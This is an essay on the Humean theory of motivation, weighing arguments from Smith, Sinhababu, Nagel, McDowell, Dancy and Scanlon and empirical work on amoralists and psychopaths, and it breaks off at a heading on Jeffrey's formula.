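The main evidence that Hume thought reason requires us to take the means to our ends is his remark that a passion may be called unreasonable when we choose means insufficient for our end. But he was describing people who are wrong about what will work, and someone who knows the means but doesn't take them isn't making that mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume never says explicitly whether failing to take the known means is contrary to reason, though his claim that no passion or action can be contrary to reason favours the sceptical reading, on which it is not. That seems the better reading of the *Treatise*. Millgram suggests that Hume may have moved towards instrumentalism by the time of the *Enquiry*, since one argument there has an instrumentalist character.

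Hume also differs from modern Humeans about what beliefs can do. Earlier in the *Treatise*, he says that belief gives an idea "a like influence on the passions" to that of a present sensation. Burning your hand makes you want to pull it away, and believing that the stove will burn you has a similar but weaker effect. In his section on morality, he says that reason can excite a passion by informing us that a suitable object for it exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume plainly holds that beliefs about future pleasure and pain cause desires.

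If a belief about future pleasure or pain can produce a desire without help from an existing one, Hume wasn't a Humean about motivation. Pigden avoids this result by pointing to the general desire for good that Hume counts among the calm passions. On this view, the belief that I'll be poor in old age makes me save only because I already care about my future. Hume's text doesn't clearly settle the matter, since he also says that desire arises from the prospect of pleasure itself. Even if Pigden is wrong, the exception covers only beliefs about pleasure and pain. It gives no reason to expect that believing something is good would move an agent that expected neither pleasure nor pain from it.

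Hume thought that only experience can tell us what causes what, including that fire causes heat. He therefore could not have claimed, as some modern Humeans do, that belief couldn't possibly motivate any agent without desire. He used this view of causation against rationalists who believed that moral truths must influence every rational mind. "'Tis one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it", he wrote, and nobody can prove in advance of experience that the first will bring about the second in all minds. By the same standard, nobody can rule out in advance a mind in which knowing virtue does have this effect. The orthogonality thesis can allow for some minds of that kind.

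## Why do modern Humeans hold that every action needs a desire?

Hume drew his arguments from observations about human beings and from a theory of ideas that few philosophers still accept. His modern followers rely on two newer arguments. Michael Smith starts from what it is to act for a reason and concludes that anyone who does so must have a desire. Neil Sinhababu argues that desire gives the best explanation of how people deliberate, resist temptation and give in to it. The Humean view is probably still dominant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Law notes in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* that Smith himself calls it a "dogma".

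### Smith's argument from goals

In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Smith (1987) argued that every motivating reason consists of a desire and a belief. A motivating reason is a psychological state that explains why someone acts, or why she would have acted if nothing had outweighed it. For example, Anna has a motivating reason to ring the bakery if she wants to order a cake and believes that she would order one by ringing. More generally, Smith held that a motivating reason to φ is a desire to ψ together with a belief that one would ψ by φ-ing.

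His argument that the desire is necessary has three premises:

1. Anyone who has a motivating reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state with which the world must fit.
3. To be in a state with which the world must fit is to desire something.
4. So anyone who has a motivating reason desires something.

Smith treats premise 1 as obvious. If Anna had no goal in ringing the bakery, her call would be more like a sneeze than something she did for a reason.

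Premises 2 and 3 depend on the idea of direction of fit. Beliefs are like a surveyor's drawing of a house, and desires are like an architect's plan for it. If the drawing shows a window where there is only brick, the surveyor should correct the drawing, but if the plan shows a window there, the builder should correct the wall.

This is only a metaphor, since Anna doesn't literally instruct the world when she wants a cake. Smith (2004), in *On Humeans, Anti-Humeans, and Motivation*, shows how to replace it with an account of what beliefs and desires do. A belief that p tends to disappear when the person perceives that not-p, while a desire that p tends to survive that perception and disposes the person to make p true. For example, a man who believes the window is shut will normally stop believing it when he sees the curtains blowing about, but a man who wants the window shut will go on wanting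 it, and will get up and shut it.

Like the desire to have the window shut, a goal doesn't disappear when someone notices that she hasn't reached it, and it disposes her to reach it. Smith concludes that having a goal is having a desire. He doesn't refer to human beings in this account, and because he doesn't refer to feelings either, it fits the calm passions that Hume thought people mistake for reason.

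### Problems with direction of fit

The philosophers David Sobel and David Copp argued in 2001 that dispositions like these don't separate beliefs from desires. A gambler can keep believing that he has a system despite contrary evidence, and a fair-weather football fan may stop wanting her team to win once she sees that it is losing. Smith can reply that he is describing what beliefs and desires tend to do, so the exceptions are still beliefs and desires, just as a heart that has stopped pumping blood is still a heart.

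The word "perception" causes a deeper problem. If perceiving that the window is open includes believing that it is open, Smith has used belief to explain belief. If it means only that the window looks open, the account gives the wrong result for illusions. A straight stick looks bent in water, but people who know about refraction still believe it is straight. Smith could say that beliefs give way only to appearances the person has no reason to distrust, but distrusting an appearance involves further beliefs. His best reply is probably to accept that the account is circular. We can't explain what a buyer is without mentioning sellers, and we may likewise have to explain mental states in terms of one another.

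*Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) instead argues that we should understand direction of fit in normative terms, as a matter of how beliefs and desires ought to relate to the world rather than how they tend to behave. This deals easily with the gambler, who ought to give up his belief even though he won't. But it doesn't help Smith much, because he needs to show that only a desire can move someone, and a rule about when people ought to give up their beliefs doesn't show what those beliefs can cause.

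Even if Smith has described belief and desire correctly, one state might play both roles. Smith says this is incoherent, because such a state would have to tend both to disappear and to persist when the person perceived that not-p. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, replies that the two roles can involve different propositions. A man who believes that adultery is wrong would give up this belief if he found a decisive reason to think it false. But the belief disposes him to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong. So it can respond to evidence about whether adultery is wrong and also motivate him to be faithful, without contradiction.

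Bromwich is right about this, and it leaves a gap in the argument at premise 3. Smith's second defence is that "besires", single states that are both beliefs and desires, are coherent but implausible. That defence depends on facts about people, such as how depression affects them, and not only on what it means to have a goal. *What the Humean Theory of Motivation Gets Wrong* (Arruda 2019) rejects the more general assumption that desires can motivate because they have some special feature, such as direction of fit, that beliefs can't have.

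### Is the theory trivial?

Smith could try to close the gap by calling the faithful man's state a desire. The state does persist when he discovers that he is being unfaithful, and it disposes him to stop. But then a moral belief that motivates someone by itself would also count as a desire, and an anti-Humean could accept the theory without changing her view.

G. F. Schueler developed this objection at length in his book *Desire* (1995). In a weak sense, a desire is any mental state that can cause action in combination with a belief about means, so every action involves a desire by definition. In a stronger and more ordinary sense, people often do things they have no desire to do. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives the example of having to tell a friend unwelcome news. The thought of doing it doesn't attract you, and you'd be glad if someone else did it first. Critics suspect that Humeans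 rely on the weak sense to make the theory plausible, then switch to the strong sense to make it interesting.

Sinhababu answers by describing desire in enough detail that the theory could turn out to be false. On his account, a desire causes action, produces pleasure and displeasure, directs attention, and grows stronger when its object is vivid. If people regularly acted from states without these other features, that would be evidence against the theory.

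He also distinguishes positive desires from aversions. We feel delight or disappointment about what we positively desire, such as a good meal, and relief or anxiety about what we are averse to, such as missing a flight. "I have no desire to tell him" usually means that the speaker has no positive desire to tell him. She may still be averse to leaving her friend in the dark, and that aversion can outweigh her aversion to upsetting him. This explains why she tells him and why she finds it unpleasant. If she were acting only on a belief that she had a reason to tell him, we would need a further explanation of the unpleasantness.

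This reply answers the charge of triviality, but it loses the generality of Smith's account. There is no obvious contradiction in a being that pursues goals without ever feeling pleased or anxious. It would have desires in Smith's sense but lack some of the marks of desire that Sinhababu finds in people.

### Where does the desire come from?

Philip Pettit pointed out that even if every action involves a desire, in whatever sense Humeans prefer, that desire might still be the product of a belief. Some rationalists think this is what happens when someone gives money to Oxfam out of duty. Smith's three premises are true of the donor, since she had a goal when she gave, but an anti-Humean can say that her goal came from reason. Thomas Nagel had called desires of this kind "motivated" desires. In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Pettit concluded that Smith had missed the central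 issue between the two sides and had given no argument that would settle it.

Pettit seems to be right. Smith's argument is about what must be true of an agent when she acts, and it doesn't address how she came to be that way. Smith himself later makes use of this. Sinhababu (2018) explains in *Précis of Humean Nature* that Smith allows the belief that an act is right to generate a new desire to do it, because a rational person acquires the desires she believes rationality requires. This lets Smith say both that moral judgements are beliefs and that they motivate.

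Because of the same gap, Smith's argument doesn't answer the motivating-belief objection. The argument could be sound even if the sand-counter's new belief about suffering created its desire to relieve suffering. To answer the objection, a Humean must also defend Sinhababu's claim that reasoning can't produce a new desire unless it starts from an existing one.

### How desire explains deliberation

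Sinhababu defends both claims in his 2009 paper and his book *Humean Nature* (2017). He takes the cases that anti-Humeans have found most convincing and argues that desire explains them better, including how they feel to the agent. He doesn't try to derive the claims from the concept of action.

Hunger illustrates the kind of evidence he has in mind. Hungry people are disposed to eat, but they are also pleased to hear that dinner is coming and displeased to hear that it isn't. They notice food more than other people do and spend more time thinking about how to get it. The sight and smell of a good meal strengthen all these effects. If desire also motivates people who act from duty, we should find the same effects in them.

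His main example is a teacher who has promised to mark his students' papers by tomorrow. As the teacher sits down to work, friends come by on their way to a party. He stays and marks, and he might say, "I'm doing what I have to do, not what I want to do." This seems to count against the Humean view. Humeans can suppose that his desire to keep promises is stronger than his desire to go to the party. That would explain what he does, but not why duty feels so different from wanting to go to a party.

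Sinhababu considers two versions of the story. In one, the teacher is tempted and weighs his options. The party seems exciting, and missing it would disappoint him. He dreads facing his students without their papers, and the thought of handing them back brings only mild satisfaction. These are the feelings we'd expect if he has a positive desire to go to the party and an aversion to breaking his promise.

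An anti-Humean can say that the teacher's dread comes from his belief that he ought to keep the promise. Sinhababu replies that everyone has to accept that aversion exists, regardless of how they explain the dread. A woman sitting outside who is surrounded by bees feels anxious and moves away, and no moral belief explains this. Since aversion explains her anxiety, it is simpler to explain the teacher's dread by aversion too than to suppose that beliefs can also produce such feelings.

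In the other version, the teacher never seriously considers leaving. He feels strongly drawn to the party and feels hardly anything about the marking, but he does the marking anyway. Sinhababu attributes this difference in feeling to vividness. A party is easy to picture, while "failing to meet an obligation" is too abstract to picture. The teacher also knows he is reliable, so he doesn't spend time imagining what would happen if he let his students down. His aversion to failing them therefore stays calm, even though it is strong.

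This can happen without any obligation. If someone offered your family $100 for you to jump out of a fourth-storey window, you would refuse without much emotion, although your aversion to dying is very strong. Now suppose a billionaire offered to give Doctors Without Borders $100 million if you jumped. You might feel you had to think about it, and your aversion would become much more violent once you began to imagine the fall. Sinhababu's account also implies that the teacher's sense of duty will become less calm if he pictures his students' disappointed faces, which seems correct.

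The case is good evidence that a desire motivates the teacher, but weaker evidence about where that desire came from. Someone who thinks beliefs produce desires will expect the belief "I ought to keep my promise" to produce an aversion to breaking it, with all the usual effects on feeling and attention. To test the claim about reasoning, we need a case in which a desire seems to be new.

### Roberta and the textile workers

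Stephen Darwall offers the example of Roberta as a case of motivation without an earlier desire. She grows up comfortably in a small town and is only vaguely aware of suffering elsewhere. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States, who suffer from brown lung and low wages and whose employers use violence to keep out unions. The film shocks her, and she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall thinks that Roberta needn't have had an earlier desire to relieve suffering, because seeing what the workers endured was enough to move her.

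Sinhababu takes Roberta's shock as evidence that she already had an aversion to suffering. People feel displeasure when they discover that the world is further from what they want than they had thought. He suggests that no other explanation of her dismay is as simple.

Darwall objects that someone with such a desire would have thought about suffering before, and Roberta hadn't. Sinhababu answers with an example from his own life. He strongly desires that no harm should come to his mother, but most days he doesn't think about it, because she is healthy and lives somewhere safe. A bad dream would be enough to activate the desire. Roberta's aversion could have been dormant for similar reasons.

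Sinhababu then imagines Pinkerton, who watches the same film and understands the workers' situation just as vividly, but dislikes working-class people and has a sadistic streak. Pinkerton looks for a summer job with the company's anti-union thugs. Sinhababu attributes the difference between the two to what they wanted beforehand.

Pinkerton is a good counterexample to the view that vivid awareness of the facts moves everyone in the same way. He is less of a problem for the view that moral beliefs motivate, because Roberta may believe that the workers' suffering is a reason to help them while Pinkerton doesn't. Sinhababu uses him only against the view about imagination.

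Roberta's shock also doesn't show that she had the aversion before she saw the film. The film might have convinced her that the workers' suffering was unjust, and this belief might have produced the aversion and the shock almost at once. Sinhababu again appeals to simplicity. Both sides accept that hunger, thirst and lust motivate people and that reasoning can't create or remove them. There is no equally clear case of a belief producing a desire unaided, so we shouldn't posit such a process unless we need it to explain something. That rule is reasonable, but it doesn't settle the matter, because Humeans posit fewer kinds of mental process only by assuming a dormant desire in everyone who seems to acquire a new moral concern, often with no evidence for it except the concern itself.

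### Weakness of will

Sinhababu's account works best for cases where people act against their own judgement. In one example, he is watching a rerun of *Buffy the Vampire Slayer* at two in the morning, though he is tired and a workshop he wants to attend starts in a few hours. He tells himself he really should go to bed, but he keeps watching for another hour.

The philosopher John Searle thinks that cases like this show a gap between deciding and acting, which the agent fills by free choice. Other options remain attractive after we've decided, and sometimes we take them. Sinhababu objects that this describes someone who changes his mind. His own case is puzzling because he still judges that he should be in bed while he stays on the sofa.

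His explanation is that vividness strengthens some effects of desire more than others. Because the programme is in front of him and the workshop isn't, his desire to watch produces much stronger feelings and has substantially more power to move him. Its control over his attention when he reflects increases less. So the calm desire to attend the workshop still guides his judgement about what to do, while the vivid desire to watch television guides his behaviour.

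This also explains why people often eat the cake or stay in a warm bed against their better judgement, but rarely give up a physical pleasure against their better judgement for the sake of something abstract. It also explains why they often break plans they made earlier in the day, when the temptation wasn't in front of them. On this view, willpower is partly the skill of looking away from the temptation or picturing the goal more clearly. This is tiring because it means turning one's attention against its natural tendency, though it can become more automatic with practice.

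A rationalist can accept nearly all of this. She can agree that vividness explains why the desire to watch television won, and still think that it overcame a belief about what was best rather than a calm desire. The case shows that, contrary to Searle, Humeans have no special difficulty with weakness of will, but it doesn't show that rationalists do.

### All possible agents or only human beings?

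Smith presents his view as a conceptual truth about what it is to have a motivating reason. If he is right, it applies to every possible agent that acts for reasons. Sinhababu's claim is only about human beings, and evidence about parties, bees and late-night television can't establish a broader one.

The empirical version still makes cognitivism and judgement internalism hard to combine. If both were true and no human belief could motivate by itself, humans couldn't make moral judgements, even if some other creature could.

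Evidence from other animals also supports only the empirical version. *Humean Moral Motivation* argues that an account of human motivation should explain how that motivation could have evolved from simpler traits like those of other animals. It claims that the Humean theory best explains why non-human primates sometimes act altruistically, and that we should therefore prefer the theory for humans too, unless there is strong evidence against it. This argument gives some support to the theory as an account of primates, but has no bearing on minds with a different history. Even among primates, a new capacity might have appeared along with language or moral argument.

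Only a conceptual version of the Humean theory would apply to all possible agents, and Smith's conceptual argument shows at most that an agent has a desire whenever they act. The claim that reasoning never produces a desire from belief alone has only empirical support here. To extend it to every possible agent, a Humean would have to show that a mind in which beliefs produced desires was impossible, and neither Smith nor Sinhababu thinks such a mind is impossible.

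Even so, the empirical version makes the motivating-belief objection harder to defend. If Sinhababu is right, human beings can believe something is good without the belief itself creating any desire to pursue it. Someone who still accepts the objection has to say that this is a human limitation, and that the belief would motivate by itself given enough intelligence or a better understanding of what is good.

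## Can a belief motivate on its own?

Smith built *The Moral Problem* around the conflict between cognitivism, judgement internalism and the Humean theory. In brief, the three claims are:

1. Cognitivism: moral judgements are beliefs.
2. Judgement internalism: sincere moral judgements always bring some motivation.
3. The Humean theory: a belief motivates only together with a desire, and a person can have either without the other.

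Skelton (1997), in *Three Accounts of Cognitivist Internalism Undermined*, explains the conflict with Smith's example of famine relief. Suppose a long argument convinces you that you ought to give money to famine relief, but at the next opportunity you say you still see no reason to give. The person who convinced you would be puzzled, because accepting that you ought to give seems to include seeing a reason to give, and people who see a reason to act usually feel some motivation to do so. Claim 1 implies that you have acquired a belief, and claim 2 implies that this belief guarantees some motivation. But according to claim 3, motivation requires a desire, which no belief can guarantee.

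Non-cognitivists give up claim 1. They think that calling an act right expresses a desire or a similar attitude, which explains why people who say it feel motivated. Externalists, including Railton, give up claim 2 and hold that moral beliefs motivate only people who care about morality or something connected with it. Anti-Humeans give up claim 3. Proctor (2010) does so in *How moral knowledge motivates*, arguing that moral truths are truths about reasons and that anyone who responds properly to a reason has some motivation to act on it. Russ Shafer-Landau gives up both 2 and 3.

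Smith tries to keep all three claims. He restricts claim 2 to practically rational people and allows their moral beliefs to produce new desires. In Sinhababu's stronger version of the Humean theory, moral beliefs cannot produce new desires, so by that standard Smith has given up claim 3 as well.

Anti-Humeans disagree among themselves about how a belief could motivate.

### Nagel on prudence

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepted that whenever someone acts intentionally, we can say that she wanted to do what she did. He thought this showed very little. Some desires, like hunger, come over us. We arrive at others by thinking, and Nagel called these "motivated". For example, a hungry person who finds the fridge empty may decide that she wants to go shopping. Humeans can explain this new desire by her hunger. But Nagel claimed that some motivated desires are explained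 by a reason alone, without any further desire.

Nagel's main example was prudence. Suppose a woman is moving to Rome next year and will need Italian there. The language doesn't interest her now, but she enrols in a class. Nagel thinks she enrols because she recognises that she will have a reason to speak Italian. We can then say that she wants to learn it, but this desire results from her seeing the reason and doesn't help explain why the reason moved her.

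A Humean will say that a person who prepares for her future already cares about it, and that this care is an ordinary desire. Nagel replied that if prudence depended on such a desire, a person who lacked it would have no reason today to prepare for needs she knows she'll have tomorrow. She might even have good reason to do something today that she'll have good reason to undo tomorrow. He thought such a person fails to see the present as just one time among others in a single life.

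Perhaps she would be irrational, but this shows only that it is irrational not to care about one's future. Humeans about motivation can agree, just as they can agree that Parfit's man who doesn't mind agony on future Tuesdays is irrational.

Nagel has a better argument, which compares prudence to logic. Someone who believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it is raining, will conclude that the match is off. She doesn't need a further belief that arguments of this form are valid. She only has to reason that way. Concern for the future could likewise be part of how people reason, rather than a desire they reason from.

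This is a good answer to the claim that there must be a desire behind prudence, but it doesn't show that there isn't one. Concern for the future varies greatly between people and gets stronger when they picture the future vividly. In both respects it is more like the desires Sinhababu describes than like a rule of inference.

### McDowell's virtuous person

In two papers from 1978 and 1979, John McDowell argued that virtue is a way of seeing situations. A kind host notices a shy guest standing alone and goes over to talk to him. McDowell thinks the way she sees the situation is enough to explain what she does. We can add that she wanted to put the guest at ease, but only because we already understand what she saw. Another host might know that the guest is shy and do nothing. According to McDowell, this second host doesn't fully appreciate what it is like to be shy, so the two hosts see the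 situation differently.

Suppose the kind host is enjoying a conversation with someone else. McDowell thought that if she is fully virtuous, the guest's need silences this pleasure, so that in these circumstances she doesn't treat it as a reason to stay at all. Most philosophers would say instead that the need outweighs the pleasure. A host who feels tempted to stay but goes over anyway has self-control, which McDowell, following Aristotle, distinguished from virtue.

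This is close to the view, which J. L. Mackie attributed to Plato, that anyone who knows the Good will pursue it, whatever else they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers today reject the idea that moral motivation ordinarily overrides everything else. McDowell can agree with them, because his claim is only about virtuous people, who may be rare.

A confidence trickster is a problem for the view that noticing a guest is shy and lonely can, on its own, move a host to be kind. The trickster may be better than the host at noticing this, and he goes over to sell the guest a worthless investment. Humeans will say that the two notice the same thing but have different desires. They can add that desires direct attention, so the host may have noticed the guest because she wanted everyone to enjoy the party.

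McDowell could reply that the trickster sees an opportunity where the host sees someone who needs company. He also argued that no rule captures what kindness requires, so we can't say what the host desires without relying on her way of seeing things. He may well be right about rules, but a desire is still a desire even if only kind people can reliably identify its object. And if we say that everyone who fails to act has failed to see, we risk making motivation part of the definition of seeing, which would leave no substantive claim for the Humean to deny.

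### Besires and depression

J. E. J. Altham coined the word "besire" in 1986 for a single state that is both a belief and a desire. If moral beliefs are besires, a man's belief that he ought to visit his sick aunt is also his desire to visit her, rather than a cause of that desire. Bromwich's example of the faithful husband suggested that this is not contradictory.

But people seem to lose the desire and keep the belief. Suppose the man visits his aunt every Sunday until he becomes depressed. He still thinks he ought to go, gives the same reasons as before, and reproaches himself for staying at home, but he is no longer motivated to go. If his moral belief and his motivation were one state, he couldn't have lost the motivation and kept the belief.

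A defender of besires might say that depression hides the motivation without destroying it. A vase is still fragile when it is packed in foam, and the man's besire might still be there even though depression stops it from having its usual effects. This fits how people usually recover: they start acting on their old moral views again without anyone convincing them anew. But Humeans can explain recovery just as easily by saying that depression weakened or suppressed a separate desire.

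Alternatively, the man's besire might have turned into an ordinary belief with the same content. A healthy person and a depressed person who both think they ought to visit their aunts would then be in different kinds of mental state, even though they accept the same evidence and draw the same conclusions. There seems to be no reason to believe this except to save the theory. Depression is therefore strong evidence that human moral beliefs aren't besires, though it doesn't show that besires are impossible.

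### Dancy's pure theory

In *Moral Reasons* (1993), Jonathan Dancy tried to reconcile the facts about depression with the view that beliefs motivate by themselves. Nagel and McDowell had allowed that desires explain some actions and beliefs explain others. Dancy thought that beliefs explain all actions, a view he called the pure theory.

On Dancy's pure theory, two beliefs move a person to act, one about how things are and one about how they would be if she acted. For example, a man believes that his neighbour's pipe is leaking and that the leak would stop if he turned a valve. The difference between these two situations moves him to turn it. He does want to turn the valve, but Dancy takes this wanting to be the state of being moved by his beliefs, not a further thing that moves him.

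Dancy held that a belief can motivate by itself without always doing so. Depression can stop a belief from motivating someone, even though the belief alone was enough to motivate them when they were well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shafer-Landau holds a similar view and says that extreme exhaustion and overwhelming contrary impulses can also stop a moral belief from motivating.

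A Humean will object that if two people have all the same beliefs and only one of them acts, the other must lack something, most obviously a desire. Dancy responds by distinguishing what moves someone from the conditions that allow it to move her. A swimmer's strokes carry her across a lake only if the lake isn't frozen, but the absence of ice doesn't propel her. In the same way, the absence of depression might allow a belief to motivate without being a further motive.

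This works well for depression, which affects nearly everything a person does, but less well for lasting differences between healthy people. Some people who believe they have a duty to contribute to famine relief write a cheque to Oxfam, while others with the same belief feel no inclination to. Anti-Humeans can look for other differences in belief, or for competing motives. If there are none, those who give differ from those who don't only in some condition that inclines them to help the hungry, and it is hard to see how that condition would differ from a desire to help.

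### Scanlon's reason-responsive desires

T. M. Scanlon's account in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) covers all judgements about reasons, not only moral ones. He thought that a rational person who judges that she has conclusive reason to do something will normally intend to do it, and that her judgement fully explains her intention. Most of our attitudes respond to judgements about reasons. Someone who is afraid of a dog, for example, will normally become less afraid when she decides that it is harmless. Hunger is different, because deciding that there is no reason to eat does not make a person less hungry.

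Scanlon thought that desires, in the most familiar sense, involve seeming to see a reason. A person with a desire keeps thinking about something in a favourable light. He might keep reading advertisements for a new computer, for instance, although he has decided that a new one would be no use to him. Scanlon argued that an urge might cause someone to act, but it doesn't help us understand why he would unless he also seems to see a reason to. He borrowed an example from Warren Quinn, of a man who feels an urge to turn on every radio he sees, though he doesn't want to hear anything and sees nothing good in turning them on.

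Humeans can point out that babies and dogs want things without making any judgements about reasons. They can also say that if rational people are disposed to do whatever they judge they have most reason to do, this disposition looks like a desire to act on good reasons. Scanlon could answer that rational people are also disposed to believe whatever the evidence supports, and nobody thinks they need a desire to follow the evidence before it can convince them. He could then ask why they should need a desire before a reason can move them to act.

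A difference between belief and action favours the Humean. People often do things that they judge they have most reason not to do, like watching television at two in the morning before an early start, but they much less often believe something while judging that the evidence is against it. We'd expect this difference if desires move us to act and respond to how vivid things are as well as to our judgements.

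Shafer-Landau offers a different kind of example, in which someone is wrong about her own desires. A woman convinces herself that she wants to be a lawyer and goes to law school. Her courses leave her unmotivated, and after a summer working as a carpenter she realises that she loves carpentry and drops out. He argues that she never wanted to be a lawyer and enrolled because she falsely believed that she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests several Humean explanations. She might have wanted to be a lawyer until she found out what studying law was like, or she might have wanted to please her parents. Her poor motivation also counts somewhat against Shafer-Landau. If her belief was enough to get her to enrol, it should have helped more with the coursework while she held it.

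### Changes of moral view

Smith's main argument for judgement internalism is that when people change their moral views, their motivation usually changes too. Suppose Jones thinks abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic. Thomson then convinces her that it is permissible. We would expect Jones to stop protesting, at least if she is a good and strong-willed person. Internalists can explain this easily, because they think moral judgements involve motivation.

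Externalists need something else to explain why her motivation changed. Smith thought they could only appeal to a standing desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. He objected that this gives good people the wrong kind of motive. A father who looks after his daughter only because he wants to do what is right seems to care about morality and not about her. Smith called caring only about rightness a "fetish" and held that good people care directly about their families, justice and other people's welfare.

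The word "only" makes the objection look stronger than it is. A father can love his daughter and also want to do what is right. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir argues that a desire to be moral can help create other concerns, which may later continue without it. For example, a woman who gives up meat out of duty might come to care about animals for their own sake. A desire to do what is right also looks much less like a fetish in someone who has just changed her mind. If Jones discovers that she has been wrong about abortion for years, we would hope she wants to do the right thing even though it isn't what she had thought it was.

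David Copp suggested that good people might instead be disposed to acquire a desire to do whatever they judge to be right, without having a general desire to do what is right. This avoids Smith's objection, but a Humean can't accept it, because it lets moral judgements produce new desires without the help of an existing one. Humeans are better off keeping the general desire, which also explains why changes of moral view make less difference to people who don't much care about being good.

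### The amoralist

An amoralist is someone who sincerely makes moral judgements but has no motivation to act on them. If amoralists are possible, the strictest form of judgement internalism is false. Internalists usually reply that apparent amoralists don't really make moral judgements. R. M. Hare said that such people use words like "wrong" in an "inverted commas" sense, to mean what other people call wrong. An unrepentant criminal who hopes for a lighter sentence might use "wrong" in this sense when he tells the judge he knows he did wrong.

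This is harder to say about a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A woman works for twenty years to help the sick and the poor because she thinks she ought to. She then decides that she has done enough and loses all motivation to continue, though she still thinks she ought to. She isn't depressed, and she seems to mean the same thing by "ought" as before.

Some internalists have responded by weakening their view. On one version, a judgement that doesn't motivate can still be a moral judgement as long as it has the right connection to judgements that do, such as the aid worker's own earlier judgements or those of other people in her community. This accommodates the aid worker, but it also allows a person to know what is right and not care, provided that she used to care or that others in her community do.

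An actual amoralist would refute strict internalism, and with it the claim that all moral beliefs are besires, but not Dancy and Shafer-Landau's view that a belief can motivate by itself without always doing so.

### Patients with brain damage

Adina Roskies (2003) argued that there are real amoralists, citing people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the brain behind the forehead. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her argument, these patients do normally on tests of intelligence and reasoning, and their moral judgements match other people's. But they have trouble following social norms. They also lack the slight change in sweating that people normally show when they see emotionally charged things. Roskies took this as evidence that their moral judgements don't motivate them, and called them a "walking counterexample" to internalism.

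She expected internalists to reply that these patients aren't practically rational. But she argued that if being practically rational just means wanting to do what one judges best, it is trivial that rational people want to do what they judge best.

Her critics attacked nearly every step of her argument. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argued that the patients may lack moral concepts or use moral words in Hare's inverted commas sense, and that those who do make moral judgements are motivated by them. The skin response is certainly weak evidence about motivation, since people can be motivated to do something without sweating. People who suffer the damage early in life often become violent, but those who suffer it as adults don't, perhaps because their moral judgements still restrain them or perhaps just out of habit. Roskies later conceded that the evidence was inconclusive because nobody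 had yet done the best tests.

### Psychopathic offenders

Psychopaths are the other obvious candidates. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, compared 14 psychopathic offenders with 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. They used 21 moral dilemmas that other researchers had already given to patients with ventromedial damage. Those patients had been unusually willing to endorse harming one person with their own hands to save several others, for instance by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. (This result is a problem for Roskies, because it suggests that their moral judgements aren't entirely normal.)

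The psychopaths gave much the same answers as the other two groups. All three were more willing to cause harm from a distance, such as by flipping a switch, than through physical contact. The psychopaths also gave similar answers about how important it is to keep promises and not to steal. Their cortisol, a stress hormone, did not rise significantly in a stressful test, while the other men's did. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths can tell right from wrong without normal emotions, but don't care.

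That conclusion is too strong. With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a real difference. In four of the eleven dilemmas about harming one person to help others, psychopaths said yes 20 to 40 per cent more often. The question was also poorly suited to the purpose, because "Would you X?" is about what people would do, not what they think is right.

In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) gave ten moral dilemmas to 102 French students, 91 of them women. They asked separately whether it was acceptable to sacrifice one person and whether the student would do it. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say that they would, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This looks like a gap between judgement and motivation, and *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites another study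 with the same pattern. However, the effect in Tassy's study was only just statistically significant, and the students were describing imaginary choices. Tassy and colleagues suggest that the Dutch study found no difference because it asked whether acts were moral. But the Dutch researchers report asking "Would you X?", so the two results are still hard to reconcile.

Another test uses the difference between moral and conventional rules. Children as young as three will say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong even then. In the 1990s, James Blair found that psychopathic prisoners often failed to draw this distinction. Surprisingly, they tended to say that breaking any rule was wrong, even if the authorities allowed it. Blair thought they were trying to look reformed in the hope of early release.

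Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl removed this incentive in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They gave 109 imprisoned offenders a list of transgressions and told them that half would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, so nobody could look good by condemning everything. An offender's overall psychopathy score didn't predict how well he sorted the list, though his IQ and some components of the score did. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong, which is a more cautious claim than that they do know.

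In *Psychopaths and blame*, Levy (2013) argues that the new task doesn't test moral belief. It asked the offenders what most people would think, and an anthropologist can answer that question about a society whose morality she rejects. Telling the offenders that exactly half of the items belonged in each group also made the task easier. According to Levy, intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers, and offenders with the emotional traits of psychopathy did worse. He predicts that psychopaths who had no reason to impress anyone would deny that some moral rules apply to them. If he is right, psychopaths have learned what other people believe about morality without believing all of it themselves, so they aren't amoralists.

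Some later evidence supports each side. The 2024 review *Beyond Trolleyology* discusses an experiment that asked some Americans whether they found certain acts acceptable and other Americans whether society would. The results suggest that people with psychopathic traits differ in their personal standards and in how well they understand society's. The type of wrong also seems to matter. In *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, psychopathic traits clearly affected judgements about frightening others but hardly affected judgements about physically hurting them. A psychopath might therefore fully understand that hitting someone is wrong and not care, but only partly understand what is wrong with threatening to.

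## Does decision theory keep belief and desire apart?

The philosopher David Lewis thought that decision theory, the mathematical theory of rational choice, could settle part of the dispute about motivation without evidence from psychology. In *Desire as Belief* (1988), he defended the Humean view that we are "moved entirely by desire" against one kind of opponent, who thinks that a rational person desires things exactly as much as she believes them to be good. Lewis argued that nobody can keep her desires matched to her beliefs in this way and also learn from evidence in the normal way. But in decision theory, different combinations of belief and desire can also produce exactly the same preferences, which seems to count against Humeans.

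### Jeffrey's formula

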